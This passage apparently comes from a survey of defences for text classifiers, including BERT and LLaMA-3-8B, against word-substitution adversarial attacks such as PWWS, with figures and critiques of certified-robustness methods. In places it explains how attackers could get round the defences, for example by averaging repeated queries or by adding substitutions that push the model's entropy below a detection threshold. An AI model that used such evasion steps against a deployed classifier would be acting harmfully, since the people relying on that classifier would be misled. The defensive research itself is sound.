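RDE, from 2022, estimates how common a classifier's internal numbers for a text are among ordinary texts, and flags the text if they are unusual. It scores at least as well as the saliency-based GradMask on AG's News, so a detector can do well without saliency. However, RDE needs access to the classifier's internal numbers, and the way it estimates what is usual matters. An older detector that fits a simple bell curve scored 91 to 94 on AG's News but only 65 to 66 on Yelp.

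### Giving synonyms the same code

In synonym encoding, the developer groups synonyms before training and gives every word in a group the same embedding. Swapping any number of words for others in their groups therefore doesn't change the classifier's output. If "film" and "flick" are in one group, though, the classifier can't learn that reviewers use "flick" for films they dislike.

Shen and colleagues tested an encoder called SEM on BERT with IMDB reviews. SEM lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.3% to 89.5% but raised its accuracy under the PWWS attack from 40.7% to 88.4%. Their own saliency-based defence, TextShield, did about as well under PWWS and about 3 points better under the genetic algorithm attack, but was about a point less accurate than SEM on unaltered reviews.

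The groups are hard to draw. "Funny" is a synonym of "laughable", and "laughable" of "ridiculous". If all three share a code, the classifier can't use these words to tell praise from contempt. If the developer splits the group, an attacker can swap words across the split. An attacker with a different thesaurus may also find replacements that the developer never grouped.

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, raise another objection. With a fixed encoding, the network trains on only one version of each text, so an altered text may still end up far from anything in the training data. Their program instead picks a replacement rate for each text within set limits, chooses that share of the words at random, and replaces each with a random synonym. It does this every time a text comes up in training, and again for each text it has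 to classify.

On IMDB, random substitution raised a word CNN's accuracy under PWWS from 13.5% to 81.2% without lowering its accuracy on unaltered reviews. Adding PWWS examples to the training data instead left the accuracy under attack at 10.5%. On Yahoo! Answers, random substitution raised an LSTM's accuracy under PWWS from 29.1% to 64.3%.

Some of this protection is probably illusory. The system makes only one random version per query, which disrupts the attacker's search, as single random masks did in the tests by Moon and colleagues. An attacker could average the results of repeated queries, which would leave only the protection from training.

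### Voting over many random copies

A defender can classify many randomly altered copies of a text and take a vote. SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu introduced in 2020, makes the copies by replacing words with random synonyms. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any model, as Goyal and colleagues note.

The vote can support a proof because the original and altered texts produce many of the same copies. Suppose the program replaces "film" with a random choice from "film", "movie", "flick" and "picture", and "flick" with a random choice from "flick", "film", "movie" and "pic". Three of the four choices are the same, so changing "film" to "flick" can affect at most a quarter of the votes. If 90% of the original text's copies receive the true label, at least 65% of the altered text's copies will too.

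The proof is stronger when the lists overlap more, but larger overlaps include less similar words. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) criticises SAFER for connecting many unrelated words in this way. In the paper's tests, SAFER gained some robustness, but its accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 96% to 82%. The paper's method, CISS, adds random noise to the network's internal representation of the text instead of changing words. It certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, about 7 points more than the next best method on each.

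Random masking needs no synonym list. Suppose a text has n words and each copy shows only k of them, chosen at random. If an attacker changes d words, the share of copies that hide all the changes is

C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. These copies look the same as copies of the original, so they receive the same labels. Even if every other copy that had received the true label now receives a wrong one, the true label's share falls by no more than the share of copies in which a change is visible.

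Take a 20-word text with 4 visible words per copy, and suppose the true label wins 90% of the votes on the original.

| Words changed | Copies that hide every change | Lowest possible vote for the true label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 63% | 53% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |

Changing two words cannot overturn this majority, whichever words the attacker chooses and whatever replaces them. The guarantee does not cover three changes. In practice, the defender usually estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so the guarantee is statistical.

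Long texts are harder to protect with random masking. If an attacker can change 10 words of a 200-word review, and each copy shows only 10 words, about 41% of the copies still contain a change. The true label then needs more than 91% of the original vote, from a classifier given only a twentieth of the review each time. Random masking therefore suits tasks in which a few words are enough to identify the label, and is much less suitable when the label depends on how words combine, as in "a dull plot but superb acting".

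### Checking every listed replacement at once

Interval bounds give a guarantee without random copies. The defender lists the allowed replacements for each word, works out the lowest and highest values they can produce, and carries these limits through the network.

In the "superb film" example, the lowest total z comes from "excellent" and "flick", with weights of 1.4 and −2.5, and the highest from the original words, with weights of 1.5 and 0. With the constant of 0.5, z must lie between

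0.5 + 1.4 − 2.5 = −0.6 and 0.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 2.0.

The probability of "positive" lies between 0.354 and 0.881. Since it can fall below 0.5, the classifier can't be certified for this text. If training raised the weight of "flick" to −1.0, the lowest z would be 0.9 and the lowest probability 0.711, so every combination of the listed words would receive the right label. The calculation doesn't use the saliency of "film". It takes one interval for each word, so 20 intervals cover all 3.7 quadrillion versions of the earlier 20-word example.

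Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). For each word, they found the smallest and largest values that each number in the embedding could take across the word and its allowed replacements. They then calculated the limits for each layer from those of the layer before. A typical IMDB review in their tests had about 10^31 allowed versions, and one had 10^271.

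The limits can be much too wide. Suppose a word has the embedding (1, 0) and its only synonym has (0, 1). The interval for each number runs from 0 to 1, so the calculation also allows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which belong to neither word. If the next layer adds the two numbers, the sum is 1 for both words, but the interval runs from 0 to 2. Such errors accumulate across layers, and according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become useless for BERT.

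Jia and colleagues reduce the problem by training the network to keep its intervals narrow. They minimise

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit of the loss,

where κ sets how much the worst case counts. Training starts with κ at zero and the intervals shrunk to the original words, and gradually increases both. The network also learns to adjust its embeddings so that the intervals fit the synonyms more closely.

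Their networks kept 75% accuracy on both IMDB and the sentence pairs of SNLI when an attacker chose replacements from the list. Ordinary networks scored 8% and 41%, and networks trained on extra altered texts scored 35% and 71%. These figures come from attacks, which can overstate robustness because, as *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) points out, a text that survives one search may still have a harmful version that the search missed. That paper seeks proofs of robustness to a set number of synonym replacements or typing errors, which is an easier requirement than robustness when every word can change.

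Training with interval bounds lowers accuracy on unaltered text. In the 2023 comparison by Shen and colleagues, it lowered a word CNN's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 88.7% to 78.6%, but raised its accuracy under PWWS from 4.4% to 72.5%. On AG's News, accuracy on unaltered text fell by only 2.9 points, and accuracy under PWWS rose from 37.5% to 80.5%. The method did worst with an LSTM on Yahoo! Answers, where accuracy fell from 71.6% to 60.2% on unaltered questions and rose only from 21.1% to 33.5% under PWWS, whereas SEM reached 59.9%. Shen and colleagues did not try interval bounds on BERT.

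Developers can keep more accuracy if they give up the proof. ASCC, a training method from 2021, trains the network on blends of each word's embedding with those of its synonyms. With ASCC, the same word CNN scored 87.8% on unaltered IMDB reviews and 69.1% under PWWS. BERT trained with ASCC scored 84.2% under PWWS.

A proof covers only the listed replacements, so a classifier with a certificate for "a superb film" can still fail on "a superb flick" if the list for "film" omits "flick". Jia and colleagues list up to eight embedding neighbours per word, while PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet. Accuracy under PWWS therefore measures how well the training carries over to other replacements, and the proof does not guarantee it. A longer list would cover some of the missing replacements, but, like a larger group in synonym encoding, it would also force the classifier to ignore real differences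 in meaning.

### Limiting slope and curvature

A June 2026 paper, *S-GBT*, presents a method that is meant to make small networks less sensitive to replacements by limiting how quickly their output can change. It builds on GBM, a 2025 method by two of the same researchers, which limits the slope of the output with respect to each input number. S-GBT also limits the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes.

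Let F be one output of the network and δ_j the change that a replacement makes to input number j. If M_j is an upper limit on the slope and T_jk an upper limit on the curvature, then

|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

The terms where j and k belong to different words describe damage that depends on replacing both words. Training adds the sums of M and T to the loss as penalties, so the network learns to keep both small.

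The inequality is correct but doesn't tighten the guarantee. M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound without the second. If the slope is never above 0.3, a change of 1 in the input can't change the output by more than 0.3. Adding a curvature term of 0.1 only raises the stated limit to 0.4. Any benefit must come from the penalty's effect on training.

The results are also hard to interpret. The paper uses the term "certified accuracy", but its numbers show how many texts survived an attack. It defines them as shares of 1,000 texts that the network had labelled correctly before the attack, which hides any loss of accuracy on unaltered texts. The last column of the table corrects for this by multiplying each share by the accuracy on unaltered texts. Each cell gives GBM first, then S-GBT.

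| Network and dataset | Accuracy before attack | Correct texts that survived PWWS | All texts labelled correctly after PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 90.2%, 79.4% | 76.3%, 80.3% | 69%, 64% |
| Bidirectional LSTM, IMDB | 89.6%, 88.4% | 76.8%, 86.1% | 69%, 76% |
| CNN, Yahoo! Answers | 72.8%, 63.3% | 66.2%, 88.6% | 48%, 56% |
| Bidirectional LSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 73.0%, 66.4% | 67.0%, 88.0% | 49%, 58% |

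By this measure, S-GBT improves on GBM by 7 to 10 points in three cases and does worse in the fourth. Even this comparison may favour S-GBT, because every figure for the older defences is below the same network's accuracy before the attack, as we would expect if those figures counted all the texts. If they did, GBM's 66.2% for the CNN on Yahoo! Answers would compare with 56% for S-GBT, and S-GBT would be behind in all four cases.

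The researchers argue that limiting curvature helps most against particle swarm attacks, which search for combinations of replacements. Their largest reported gain, 23.4 points for the CNN on Yahoo! Answers, is against such an attack. But the gain against PWWS on the same network is 22.4 points when calculated from the table's figures (the paper prints 15.8), so the experiment gives little support to their argument. The method also can't handle deleted words, and the tests cover only CNNs and LSTMs.

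### Using a language model as the inspector

A language model can check the whole text for problems without a synonym list or a saliency score. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It prompts the model to check the characters, words, sentence structure and meaning in turn. The model then returns a cleaned text and an explanation, and GPT-3.5-turbo classifies the cleaned text.

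Against PromptAttack, in which a language model writes the altered texts, the system reduced the attack success rate from 56.0% to 40.9% on short film reviews, from 38.7% to 30.1% on IMDB, and from 34.3% to 13.2% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The tests compared the system only with no defence and did not include PWWS.

One example shows how much such a system has to guess. A review called a film sad and touching, criticised its ending, and concluded, "But, except for that, I hate the movie." DeepSeek-Reasoner changed "hate" to "love" because the rest of the review was favourable. This undid the attack, but the same rule could reverse a real reviewer's unexpected verdict. The study measures attack success, similarity to the original text and the quality of the explanations, but not how often the system corrupts unaltered texts.

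Abouzaid and colleagues (June 2026) instead use signs of uncertainty in the model under attack, LLaMA-3-8B. One component measures the entropy of the model's first answer word,

H = −Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the probability of each possible word. H is high when the model spreads its probability over many words, and the component rejects the text if H exceeds a threshold set for each dataset. PWWS raised H by an average of 0.48 and TextFooler by 0.55, but changes to single characters raised it by only 0.12. Another component asks the model whether it is sure of its answer. A third removes the strongest shared pattern from the model's internal representation of the text. A small network then decides which component to trust for each text.

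On a fact-checking dataset attacked with a mixture of word and character changes, the combined system cut the attack success rate from 75.5% to 13.2%, mainly by rejecting 81% of the attacked texts without classifying them. Its reported accuracy of 89.4% covers only the remaining 19%. It also rejected 14% of the unaltered texts in this dataset and 22% in another. The component that changes the internal representation never rejects texts, and on its own it raised accuracy under attack from 24.5% to 76.3%. Part of that gain comes from better performance on the task itself, since the component also raised accuracy on unaltered texts from 51.8% to 81.7%.

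Abouzaid and colleagues leave attacks on the combined system to future work. An attacker might be able to evade this system too by replacing extra words after the label changes, which could lower the entropy below the threshold.
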